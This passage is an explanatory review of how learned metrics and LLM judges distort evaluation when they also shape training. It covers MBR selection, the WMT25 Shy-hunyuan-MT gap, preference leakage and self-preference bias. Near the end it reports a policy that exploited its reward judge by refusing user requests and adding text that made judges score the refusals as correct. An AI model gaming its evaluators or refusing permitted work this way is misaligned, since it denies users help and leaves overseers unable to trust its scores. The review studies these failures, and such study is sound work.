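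| MBR with BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 | 1.29 | 38.91 |
| MBR with chrF | 87.15 | 72.78 | 81.16 | 1.42 | 43.45 |

Selecting with COMET raised the COMET score by 1.16 points. In an ordinary comparison, a lead of that size would mean that people prefer the higher-scoring system more than 90% of the time. But BLEURT fell slightly, and chrF fell by 3.48 points. Selecting with BLEURT raised BLEURT by a large amount and lowered COMET slightly.

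The selected translations weren't necessarily worse. A good translation can lose points on chrF by using different words from the reference, and CometKiwi and MetricX both scored the selected translations higher than the greedy ones. Pombal and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which people preferred translations selected with learned metrics. In the other three language directions they tested, the learned metrics also agreed with one another. But the table does show that a COMET gain can't be interpreted in the usual way when COMET also selected the translations.

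LLM judges showed the same pattern. Pombal and colleagues used two, Prometheus 2 and InstructScore, to select translations from Chinese to English. Selecting with Prometheus raised its average score from 3.54 to 4.06, while COMET fell from 81.58 to 80.78 and chrF from 49.80 to 46.99. Selecting with InstructScore raised its average from −6.07 to −4.86, and both translation metrics fell. Each LLM judge scored the other's selections slightly higher than the greedy translations, but scored its own selections much higher.

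The distortion is clearer in single translations. As a control, Pombal and colleagues replaced their 7-billion-parameter translation model with a 70-billion-parameter version, an improvement that involved no metric. COMET and chrF agreed on the direction of the change for more than 70% of translations. When they instead kept the smaller model and selected translations with COMET, the two metrics agreed for about 63%, and for about a third COMET rose while chrF fell. Where chrF did not change, COMET rose by almost 2 points on average. Selecting with BLEURT also raised COMET relative to chrF, but by less, so grading with a related metric reduced the distortion but did not remove it.

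Pombal and colleagues then repeated the comparison with human scores from WMT24, the 2024 Conference on Machine Translation, which runs a competition for translation systems. One entry, a 70-billion-parameter model called Tower-v2, had used COMET to select its English-Chinese translations. Human raters scored GPT-4 highest for this language pair. The researchers compared both systems with four others that had not used COMET and found the same distortion. COMET overstated Tower-v2's advantage relative to the human scores.

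### Filtering training data with a metric

Indirect interference did less harm. Pombal and colleagues trained copies of a small language model on examples that one of three metrics had picked, or on the same number of random ones. These are the English-Chinese scores, using versions of the learned metrics that need no reference:

| Training examples chosen by | CometKiwi | xCOMET | MetricX (lower is better) | chrF |
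|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 67.79 | 69.47 | 3.93 | 24.36 |
| CometKiwi | 72.99 | 73.23 | 2.59 | 26.57 |
| xCOMET | 68.54 | 74.75 | 3.30 | 26.13 |
| MetricX | 72.08 | 73.81 | 2.44 | 24.04 |

Every learned metric favoured the model trained on its own choices, but nearly all of them scored filtering above random selection. CometKiwi filtering improved every score in all the language pairs tested. The results are good evidence that filtering helps, but they can't show which filter is best.

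These results also allow a rough estimate of the inflation. Measured by CometKiwi, the gain was 5.20 points with its own filter and 4.29 with MetricX's. If the two filters were equally good, the difference of 0.91, about a sixth of the larger gain, would be inflation from fitting to CometKiwi. The same calculation for MetricX gives about a tenth. Both estimates leave out any errors that the two metrics share, and nobody collected human ratings for these models.

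Training on a metric's preferences can also produce improvements that people confirm. Direct Quality Optimization, a variant of DPO described in the *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation*, replaces human preferences with those of a quality-estimation model. It improved every language of a multilingual model, even when the developers applied it to only some of them, and both human evaluation and automatic metrics confirmed the gains.

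### Shy-hunyuan-MT at WMT25

*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest comparison between learned judges and people. The 2025 competition had 60 systems, too many for people to rate, so the organisers first ranked them by AutoRank. For most languages, AutoRank averaged five evaluations, two from LLM judges (GPT-4.1 and Command A) and three from learned metrics (MetricX, xCOMET and CometKiwi). The best system for a language pair gets an AutoRank of 1, and higher numbers are worse.

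People then rated about 18 systems for each of 16 language pairs. For most pairs, annotators marked the errors in each paragraph and scored it from 0 to 100. AutoRank partly determined which systems they saw, so they might never have rated a system that the metrics underrated.

A system called Shy-hunyuan-MT had the best AutoRank for 15 of the 16 pairs. The human results were less impressive. A range of ranks means that the differences within it were not statistically significant:

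| From English to | Human score, Shy-hunyuan-MT | Human rank | Highest human score for another system | That system's AutoRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 78.7 | 1–4 | 79.4 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 4.4 |
| Chinese | 88.2 | 2–4 | 88.4 (Algharb) | 4.2 |
| Czech | 87.1 | 2 | 88.7 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 3.4 |
| Russian | 80.2 | 2 | 83.4 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 4.4 |
| Estonian | 70.3 | 5–6 | 78.8 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 2.5 |
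| Icelandic | 63.2 | 5 | 77.6 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 1.8 |
| Japanese | 79.9 | 8–12 | 85.8 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 2.5 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 3.2 | 11–16 | 77.0 (GPT-4.1) | 6.7 |

AutoRank used learned judges for 14 of the 16 pairs, and Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in all of them. Its median rank by human score among the machine systems for those pairs was fourth, and it was statistically tied for first only in Italian and Korean. Kocmi and colleagues describe its human results as considerably lower than those of the top systems, and the gaps are large in Estonian, Icelandic, Japanese and Egyptian Arabic. But it was within four points of the best system in eight of the twelve pairs scored on a 100-point scale.

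People also rated Shy-hunyuan-MT best for 10 language pairs in the competition's category for open models of up to 20 billion parameters. The organisers of the next competition, WMT (2026), recommended it to new participants as a starting point. It was a strong system, although the learned judges were wrong to rank it above everything else.

Kocmi and colleagues suggest that the system's training may explain the gap. They report that its developers used reinforcement learning with rewards from XCOMET-XXL and from GEMBA, a prompt for LLM judges, run on DeepSeek V3. None of AutoRank's five judges was identical to a reported training judge, but three were closely related, namely XCOMET-XL, which is a smaller version of XCOMET-XXL, and two other language models given a GEMBA prompt. Several other systems also ranked higher in the automatic evaluation than in the human one, and at least some of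 them had used metrics in training or to choose among outputs. The organisers' *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) had warned that the automatic results might favour systems that re-rank their outputs, and said that a human ranking would replace those results.

The explanation is plausible, but the competition results can't confirm it. Nobody entered a copy of Shy-hunyuan-MT trained without the metrics, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which people usually rated best, differs from it in many other ways. The gap also varies greatly between languages. For Maasai, the organisers had no reliable learned metric, so they relied on chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts words. Shy-hunyuan-MT still ranked first on chrF++, while people ranked it sixth, with a score of 4.8 out of 100. An automatic ranking can therefore overrate the system even without a learned judge.

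Egyptian Arabic is another doubtful case. People also gave three other systems with AutoRanks between 2.5 and 3.5 scores below 4 points, while they gave Command A, with a much worse AutoRank of 8.6, a score of 74. Perhaps the low-scoring systems wrote standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian dialect. CometKiwi, at least, does not check whether a translation is in the right language. If so, most of the gap in this pair comes from a mistake the judges would have made about any system, however it was trained.

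The human scores are also inexact. Where two annotators rated the same paragraphs, their scores correlated at only 0.23 for Chinese and 0.28 for Japanese, compared with 0.53 for Estonian, 0.69 for Icelandic and 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic. We can therefore infer little about inflation from the small deficit in Chinese, but the larger deficits in Estonian and Icelandic are better evidence.

### Metrics on recent translations

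Part of the disagreement at WMT25 may come from metrics that are poor at comparing strong systems. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) took about 200 English paragraphs from WMT25 for each target language, Chinese and Russian. For each paragraph, they drew eight translations at random and ranked them with metrics and LLM judges. They measured agreement with the human ranking using a rank correlation, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. The best metric scored 5.2 for Chinese and 8.6 for Russian. Two LLM judges, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored about 21 to 23 for Chinese and 30 to 31 for Russian when comparing the translations in pairs.

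Wu and colleagues conclude that the traditional metrics "completely fail" at this task. *In the Blind* (2026) reports a similar result for translations by 37 WMT25 systems. Three metrics matched human preferences in only 56 to 58% of comparisons between single translations.

These figures should be compared with a human baseline, because single ratings of good translations are noisy. In *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report on Tencent's translation models, ten professional annotators each scored 651 translations between Chinese and English. Experts then revised the scores and averaged them to get a standard. Judged by that standard, the annotators picked the better of two translations only 54.7% of the time on average, even though the standard was built from their own scores. An LLM-based evaluator reached 59.9%, ahead of seven of the ten annotators. *In the Blind* used different data, so the percentages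 aren't directly comparable, but an accuracy of 56 to 58% doesn't show that a metric is much worse than one additional annotator.

It is also hard to tell here whether a metric is weak or whether earlier use of metrics interfered with the test. Many WMT25 teams had used metrics to filter data, give rewards or choose outputs, which may have left fewer differences for the metrics to detect, as in Dietz and colleagues' search experiment. A low correlation on this set may therefore understate how well a metric would work on translations that nobody had optimized for it.

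Wu and colleagues used Gemini 3.5 Flash to select the translations for their 2026 entry. Their offline test supports this choice, since people had scored the candidates independently of Gemini. But it doesn't show how accurately Gemini grades translations it has already selected.

For the 2026 competition, WMT announced that people would evaluate all systems, apart from obviously broken ones, and that there would be no preliminary automatic ranking. The organisers also planned to compare the metrics themselves with the human results. *Hy-MT3* reproduces some of the findings, averaged over eight language directions, with 1 as the highest possible agreement:

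| Evaluator | Agreement with people on whole systems | Agreement on single translations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash as an LLM judge | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| chrF | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| COMET (2022 version) | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 0.822 | 0.540 |
| CometKiwi (2022 version) | 0.724 | 0.426 |

On whole systems, chrF agreed with people more closely than all three older learned metrics did, although it only counts matching characters. Interference could produce this pattern, since developers often optimize for COMET and its relatives and rarely for chrF. But the task had also changed. In 2026, systems had to follow instructions about style, terminology and format, and the organisers counted failures to do so as translation errors. Metrics that aren't given the instructions can't detect these failures directly, but chrF may detect some by comparing the output with a reference that follows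 the instructions. The LLM judge did best on both measures without a reference, so the weakness did not extend to all learned judges.

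## Does a judge favour models trained on data from a related model?

Several teams at WMT25 trained on the scores of learned metrics. A judge can also influence a policy by writing its training data, because developers often fine-tune one language model on another's answers. If GPT-4o writes those answers and later grades the policy, it may favour a style that the policy copied from it.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named this problem in *Preference Leakage*. They call the model that learns from generated answers the student. Leakage occurs when a judge scores a student too highly because the judge is related to the model that wrote the student's training data. The judge and the model that wrote the data can be the same model, one can descend from the other through further fine-tuning or training on its output, or they can belong to the same family. Models in the same family, such as two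 versions of GPT, probably have similar designs and overlapping training data.

### The preference leakage score

The measure requires two students and two judges. Suppose that GPT-4o wrote the training answers for one student and Gemini 1.5 wrote them for another. Both GPT-4o and Gemini then judge a contest between the students. Let $W_{ij}$ be the win rate that judge *j* gives the student of model *i*, and let $A_{ij}$ be the average of the two judges' win rates for that student. The preference leakage score is:

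$$\mathrm{PLS}(i,j)=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii}-A_{ij}}{A_{ij}}+\frac{W_{jj}-A_{ji}}{A_{ji}}\right),\qquad A_{ij}=\frac{W_{ii}+W_{ij}}{2}$$

Li and colleagues work through a case from AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark with 805 questions:

| Judge | GPT-4o's student wins | Gemini's student wins |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.1% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 36.8% | 63.2% |

GPT-4o's student has an average win rate of 45.95%. GPT-4o as judge gives it a win rate 9.15 points higher, which is 19.9% of the average. Gemini's student averages 54.05%, and Gemini as judge also gives it a win rate 9.15 points higher, or 16.9% of the average. The score is the mean of these two percentages, 18.4%. When the students are evenly matched and there are no ties, the score is nearly the same as the gap between the win rates the two judges give the same student, which is 18.3 points here.

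### How large is the effect?

For the main experiment, Li and colleagues took 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection of instructions. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered all of them. The researchers fine-tuned separate copies of Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B on each set of answers. They started from the pretrained versions, since the chat versions might already have learned from other models' output. The three data generators then judged the students on AlpacaEval 2.0 and on the 500 harder questions of Arena-Hard. An additional experiment included Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These are the scores averaged over both benchmarks:

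| Data generators and judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 | −3.5% | 0.9% |

The judges disagreed in the expected direction for four of the six pairs, often by enough to change which student won. Repeating the main experiment barely changed the results, but the size of the effect depended on the judges' instructions. With a reworded prompt, the Arena-Hard score for GPT-4o and Gemini rose from 28.7% to 38.7% with the Mistral students. Smaller students generally had higher scores, but not always.

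Li and colleagues studied looser relations using the Mistral students and the GPT-4o and Gemini pair:

| Relation between data generator and judge | Average score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator had learned from the judge's answers, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Generator had learned from the judge's answers, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

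In the second and third rows, a Mistral model that had learned from GPT-4o or Gemini wrote the answers used to train a new Mistral student. Most of the effect remained after this extra step, so it could affect a developer who had never used the judge's own text.

In the same-series test, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The different-series test used the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro as judges, and the gap fell from 8.9% to 2.8%. This may be because the older judges were less closely related to the students' teachers, as Li and colleagues suggest. But weaker judges could also have caused the drop, since random errors pull win rates towards 50%. If the older judges had reversed 30% of their verdicts at random, a gap of 8.9% would have shrunk to about 3.6%.

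The training method mattered too. Supervised fine-tuning on the generated answers gave the 23.6% above, while DPO gave 5.2%. For DPO, the researchers first trained the policy on human-written data and sampled two responses to each prompt, then had GPT-4o or Gemini choose the better one. Putting four of a generator's answers in the prompt as examples, without training, gave −2.7%.

The DPO result is initially surprising because that run used the same judge for training and evaluation, which is the most direct form of circularity. However, picking the better of two responses is weak selection, while supervised fine-tuning trains the student to write like the generator in every answer. The score also measures only differences between the judges, not errors they share, so 5.2% does not measure how much DPO inflated the win rates.

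Developers usually mix data from several sources. When Li and colleagues replaced part of the generated data with human-written answers or answers from other models, the score fell roughly in line with the share of generated data that remained. They found no threshold below which the effect disappeared.

### What does the student inherit?

A judge might favour its student because it recognizes the student's writing. Li and colleagues tested this by asking each judge whether a response came from a model trained on that judge's data. The judges were right 41 to 53% of the time. When they had to pick their student's response out of two, they were right 30 to 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

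A small BERT classifier trained on labelled examples nevertheless identified, with 82.4% accuracy, which of three students had written a response. Guessing would give about 33%. The judges could therefore have responded to traits of the text without being able to identify its source.

To find out which traits mattered, the researchers had another model, Qwen-3-8B, rewrite the responses to remove distinctive style, format or wording while keeping the meaning. They used Gemini 2.0 as a judge because Gemini 1.5 was no longer available:

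| Responses judged | GPT-4o and Gemini | Llama 3.3 and Gemini | GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.5% | 18.8% | 2.3% |
| Style removed | 9.0% | 14.6% | 3.3% |
| Format removed | 9.8% | 14.5% | 1.9% |
| Wording removed | 11.2% | 18.2% | 2.4% |

Rewriting all responses with one model makes them more alike, which could lower the score regardless of what the rewriting was meant to remove. But changing the wording had little effect for Llama and Gemini, which suggests that this is not the whole explanation. Style and format therefore probably explain part of the effect, and leakage was also lowest for mathematics questions, where style should matter least. Even so, much of the effect remained after each change.

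### Traits passed on through scores alone

The students in the main experiment could copy text, but Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether a judge can pass on a trait to a student that sees none of the judge's writing. The title refers to subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's trait from data that show no visible sign of it.

Kim and Choi used Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B as students. The students wrote lists of invented words or decimal numbers and were trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares the scores of several attempts at the same prompt. The judge was the student's own base model, prompted or fine-tuned to favour a certain animal, such as elephants. Each list's score was its log-probability under the judge. A paired student started with the same weights but had a judge that favoured a different animal.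 After 80 training steps, Kim and Choi measured how far the two students' own preferences had moved apart.

The researchers tested 48 combinations of student, judge, type of list and pair of animals. Two failed an initial check, and 17 showed transfer at a 5% false-discovery rate, meaning that about one in twenty such findings should be false. Some of the 17 used lists containing only numbers. In two combinations, the researchers also gave both students the average of the two judges' scores, and the transfer disappeared. This is good evidence that the difference between the judges' scores caused the transfer.

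The effects were small. A typical effect changed the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 7%, and the students' actual answers rarely changed. Judges that favoured rude or harsh answers also shifted how some Qwen students described themselves, by at most about one percentage point on the paper's measure of choice. In two of the twelve tests of such dispositions, the student's preference had moved away from the judge's by the end of training.

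Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from the other student's family or was an 8-billion-parameter model, even one from the student's own family. Transfer was therefore much more restricted than leakage through text, where a Mistral student could take on traits of GPT-4o. Developers also usually ask an LLM judge for a verdict or a mark rather than a log-probability. No judge graded the finished students against each other, so the experiment shows that scores can carry a hidden trait into a policy, but not that a related judge used for evaluation would then reward it.

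### Which judge is right?

The preference leakage score uses no human labels, so it can show that two judges disagree but not which one is wrong. In the worked example, GPT-4o gave its student a win rate of 55.1% and Gemini gave the same student 36.8%. The score is 18.4% whatever win rate people would give that student. If they would give it 46%, each judge favours its own student by about 9 points. If they would give it 55%, GPT-4o is accurate and Gemini overrates its own student by 18 points. If they would give it 37%, Gemini is accurate and GPT-4o overrates its own student by 18 points.

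A score near zero is just as ambiguous. The table of pairs doesn't show whether GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 both judge each other's students fairly or share a preference for one model's students.

Li and colleagues had three human annotators compare the students' responses to 100 AlpacaEval questions, and took the majority view. Compared with that view, Gemini favoured its students most, followed by GPT-4o and then Llama. This supports the claim that at least some of the disagreement is bias. But a win rate from 100 questions has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the individual estimates are rough.

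They also looked for leakage on AlpacaEval 2.0, a public leaderboard judged by GPT-4. The three Vicuna models, which were trained on GPT output, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher there than on LMArena (the current name of Chatbot Arena), where people vote. This is weak evidence, because the difference is four places in total on a list of 41 models, and the two leaderboards use different questions.

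A further test compared ways of correcting the judge, using pairs of responses that people had already labelled. Li and colleagues defined error bias as the judge's error rate when people preferred the other response minus its error rate when they preferred the favoured model's. If the judge was wrong in 60 of 200 cases of the first kind (30%) and 36 of 300 of the second (12%), the error bias is 18 percentage points.

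| Correction | Error bias |
|---|---|
| None | 17.8 |
| Warning the judge to be impartial | 18.3 |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | 15.6 |
| Paraphrasing | 18.7 |
| One overall adjustment (auto-calibration) | 20.7 |
| An adjustment based on similar examples (contextual calibration) | 7.3 |

Contextual calibration estimates the bias from a separate set of similar cases and corrects new verdicts for it. It was the only correction that helped much, but it is less clear that the bias it corrected was leakage. The paper's appendix describes each pair as a response by GPT-4 and one by a student such as Vicuna, with GPT-4 as the favoured model. If that description is right, the test mainly measures a preference for GPT-4's own writing over its student's.

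### Self-preference and whether quality justifies it

Self-preference is a judge's preference for its own writing. Nahhas, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking*, distinguish this bias in the judge from leakage, which is a flaw in an evaluation whose training and grading signals overlap. Even strong self-preference does no harm when the judge compares two models unrelated to it, but leakage can occur even when none of the judge's own responses are being compared.

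Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, define self-preference as rating one's own text higher than other text that people consider equally good. In their experiments with news summaries, GPT-4 distinguished its own summaries from those of people and two other models with 73.5% accuracy. When GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were fine-tuned to recognize their own summaries, their self-preference rose roughly linearly with their ability to do so. The leakage results suggest that favouritism does not require recognition, since judges favoured student models they could not identify.

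A strong model may also prefer its own answers because they are better. Chen, Wei and colleagues tested this in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025), using questions with checkable answers. On mathematics questions where only one of two answers was correct, Qwen2.5-72B was right about 97% of the time when it chose its own. But when its own answer was the wrong one, it still chose it 86% of the time. The model rarely answered incorrectly, so these cases had little effect on the 97% figure.

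A judge that chooses its own wrong answer isn't necessarily favouring itself, because a model that can't solve a problem may find any wrong answer to it convincing. To control for this, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference exceeded this control. When they repeated the news-summary experiments, GPT-4 was more likely to vote for other models' inferior summaries than for its own. Qwen2.5-72B still favoured its own wrong answers by about 20 points in mathematics and general knowledge, although the mathematics figure comes from only 20 questions.

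On open-ended questions, researchers need some other measure of quality. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares a judge's scores for its own responses with independent "gold" judgments. When the scores are numerical, a judge that is lenient to every model could appear to favour itself in this comparison. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a regression that estimates each judge's general leniency separately, with human ratings of more than 5,000 responses as the standard. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own responses and those of related models, while Llama 3 8B underrated its own. The bias was around 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is small but similar to the difference between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

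In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) measured family preference by having models from four open families judge one another, with no model grading its own output. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's responses 62.0% of the available support, far more than it gave the other families. But Qwen was also the strongest family, and the other judges gave it 54.4%, so the difference of 7.6 points is a better estimate of family preference. The difference was also 7.6 points for Yi, whose responses got 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others, even though the Yi judge's scores alone showed no sign of favouritism. Estimates for the four families ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points.

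Those estimates still come from disagreement between judges, so Awuni and colleagues added human labels for 248 comparisons. This barely changed the family effect. Two annotators agreed on only two-thirds of items, and labels this noisy can't fully control for differences in quality. Still, the result is stronger evidence of bias than disagreement alone.

The study also found that judges favoured text that was more predictable to them. The typical probability a judge assigned to each token was about 0.50 for text from its own family and 0.25 for other text. Adjusting for predictability reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. Fine-tuning on a model's answers should make a student's text more predictable to that model, so predictability could also explain part of preference leakage, but Li and colleagues did not measure it.

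Judges do not always favour their own model family. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) used GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 to grade explanations of how parts of a neural network work, and reports no consistent advantage for a judge's own family. The Gemini judge gave GPT's descriptions higher quality scores than the GPT judge did. On task accuracy, each judge scored its own family 5 or 6 points higher than the other judge did, but the ranking stayed the same because the gaps between systems were larger than that.

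### When the same model is good enough

The machine-learning engineer Hamel Husain thinks it is usually fine to use one model for both the main task and evaluation, because judging is a different task and what matters is whether the judge agrees with people (*Can I use the same model for both the main task and evaluation?*, AI Evals FAQ, 2025). His advice concerns narrow yes-or-no questions, such as whether a reply contains a certain fault. He recommends that developers test the judge on labelled examples they did not use to write its instructions, measuring its true positive rate (the share of good outputs it passes) and true negative rate (the share of bad outputs it fails). If the rates stay low, he suggests trying a different model.

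This check adds the human standard missing from the preference leakage score. There is also some evidence that narrow questions reduce bias. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found comparatively little bias on the more verifiable criteria of HealthBench, a medical benchmark, although one small Gemma model overrated itself by nearly 11 points overall.

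However, a judge can have good average rates and still favour one model. Suppose two models each produce good outputs 70% of the time, and the judge passes 95% of the good outputs from both. It fails 80% of the bad outputs from a related student and 100% of those from the other model. If the test set contains the same number of bad outputs from each, the overall true negative rate is 90%. But the judge passes 72.5% of the student's outputs and 66.5% of the other model's, a 6-point lead for the student even though the models are equally good. Developers comparing models should therefore calculate the true positive and true negative rates separately for each one.

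## Do gains survive a judge that played no part in training?

The most common safeguard against circularity is to grade a policy with a different judge from the one used to train it. This removes the inflation in its scores only if the two judges make unrelated mistakes. Improvements persisted under a separate judge in several studies from 2026, but in another, a policy got very high scores from a judge outside its training by refusing to do what users asked.

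### High scores for refusals

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, compared training judges that give a score immediately with ones that first write out their reasoning. They used the gold-reward-model design, with GPT-OSS-120B as the gold judge:

1. GPT-OSS-120B scored about 164,000 responses from 0 to 9.
2. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 models to predict these scores. The judges without reasoning had 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Those with reasoning had up to 8 billion, and learned from GPT-OSS-120B's written reasoning as well as its scores.
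3. These judges supplied the rewards for training policies built on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, for up to 1,200 steps.
4. Both the training judge and GPT-OSS-120B graded the policies on 1,000 held-out prompts.

The judges without reasoning produced the usual overoptimization. Most policies eventually got the maximum score of 9 from their training judge, while their gold scores rose and then fell. Larger judges allowed a higher peak and delayed the fall, but neither size nor a KL penalty prevented it.

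With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, both scores rose. The gold scores improved slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Liu and colleagues read over 100 outputs from the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter judge and found that it consistently refused the request and added text that led judges to treat the refusal as correct. The scores alone did not reveal this behavior, and the gold judge still failed to catch it after they revised its instructions several times.

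The policy was also tested on Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with a baseline's. GPT-4.1 had played no part in the training, and the prompts and grading format were different. The policy scored 89.6% on creative writing against Gemini 2.0 Flash, close to the 92.4% of OpenAI's o3, but only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts. A second Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, also by exploiting the judge. Policies built on the two Qwen models did not do as well.

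A judge from another company can therefore share the training judge's errors, since Qwen3 comes from Alibaba and GPT-4.1 from OpenAI. However, GPT-4.1 had some connection to the training, because the Qwen3 judges learned from scores and reasoning produced by GPT-OSS-120B, another OpenAI model. Gemini 2.5, Arena-Hard-V2's other standard judge, would have been a stricter test.

Agreement with the gold judge did not predict which training judges would lead to high gold scores. In this table, 0 is chance agreement and 100 is perfect:

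| Training judge | Agreement with gold judge | Policies' final gold scores |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the gold judge | 89.7 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning, trained without the gold judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning learned from the gold judge | 89.3 | High |
| 4B, reasoning learned from the gold judge | 85.9 | High |

Only the judges that had learned the gold judge's reasoning led to high gold scores. Liu and colleagues conclude that this supervision can be critical. But a judge that copies another's reasoning may also copy its weaknesses, so an exploit that works on one also works on the other. The high gold scores would then reflect more shared errors, not better judging. The experiment can't fully separate these explanations, but the refusals suggest that shared weaknesses played a large part.

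Someone should read the outputs even when a held-out score is rising. If 3% of a policy's outputs contain an obvious exploit, a random sample of 100 has a 95% chance of including at least one. Reading is less likely to reveal a mild bias, such as answers that are slightly too long.

### Gains that persisted

*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence that gains can survive a change of judge. When a judge grades with a rubric, developers usually add up the points for each criterion. The paper's method, GEAR, gives less credit for a criterion if the response fails another criterion on which the first depends. For example, a response with wrong facts gets less credit for using evidence.

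Qwen3-8B was the training judge, and the larger Qwen3-32B graded the results on medical, writing and legal benchmarks. Compared with simple addition, GEAR raised the average score from 66.4 to 72.6 for a policy built on Qwen2.5-7B, and from 66.6 to 73.9 for one built on Llama-3.1-8B. Because two Qwen3 models may well share errors, Lv and colleagues also graded the policies with each benchmark's own protocol. These are GEAR's gains in points, averaged over both policies:

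| Benchmark | Gain under Qwen3-32B | Benchmark's own judge | Gain under that judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 7.3 | GPT-4.1 | 6.3 |
| WritingBench | 5.9 | A released critic model | 5.4 |
| PLawBench | 7.1 | Gemini | 6.3 |

The gains were about a tenth smaller on average under the benchmarks' own judges. Inflation could explain the difference, but so could differences in how the judges use the scale. In a blind comparison of 250 pairs of responses, people preferred GEAR's 72.9% of the time, excluding ties. They judged how well the responses fitted the rubric, not whether the facts were right. The comparison was fairer than many because both methods had trained on the same judge and so had similar exposure to it.

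In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), Lumer, Sen and colleagues improved an agent's instructions instead of its weights. The agent, built on GPT-5.4, searches a document collection and writes a report with citations. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, repeatedly rewrote the instructions using feedback from smaller OpenAI judges on whether the citations were relevant and supported the claims. On the 24 tasks used to choose the best version, the score rose by 0.202. On 500 tasks about new topics, the same judges measured a gain of 0.079, from 0.702 to 0.781. Lumer and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to choosing the winner on a small, noisy set of tasks, an error that testing on new tasks corrects.

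They then regraded 12 of the new tasks with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The gain was 0.129 under Claude and 0.069 under the OpenAI judges. Inflation would have made the gain larger under the OpenAI judges. With only 12 tasks, each gain has a standard error of about 0.09, estimated from the variation across the 500 tasks, so neither is clearly above zero. The result gives no sign of inflation but can't rule it out. Any inflation was probably small, because the search produced only six new versions of the instructions and so had little chance to select for the judges' errors.

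A policy has less opportunity to exploit a judge that never sees the policy's output. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen3 model to rewrite search queries. A second, unchanged model then answered the user's question from the documents the search returned. They rewarded some policies only for finding the right documents. For others, the reward also included an LLM judge's score of the queries, based on a rubric drawn from expert opinions.

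Two judges that played no part in training, one from the OpenCompass evaluation project and the other Mistral-7B, scored the final answers without seeing the rubric. With three documents per question, adding the rubric raised their average score from 0.7432 to 0.7554. This is only about a tenth of a point on their ten-point scale, but the share of questions for which the search found the answer, measured without a learned judge, also rose from 71.9% to 74.0%. Both judges scored every rubric-trained policy above the one without a rubric, but they ranked the three versions of the rubric reward differently, so their scores don't show which version was best.

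*PsyEvo* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also kept the final grader out of training. In its counselling system, Qwen3-32B writes several replies and compares them, and the system learns from the comparisons. Gemini-3-Flash graded the finished conversations, for reporting only. It gave the full system an overall score of 7.684, compared with 7.028 for Qwen3-32B alone and 7.363 for Gemini-3.8-Flash, a model from the grader's own family. However, another language model played the clients, so these scores can't show that real clients would benefit.

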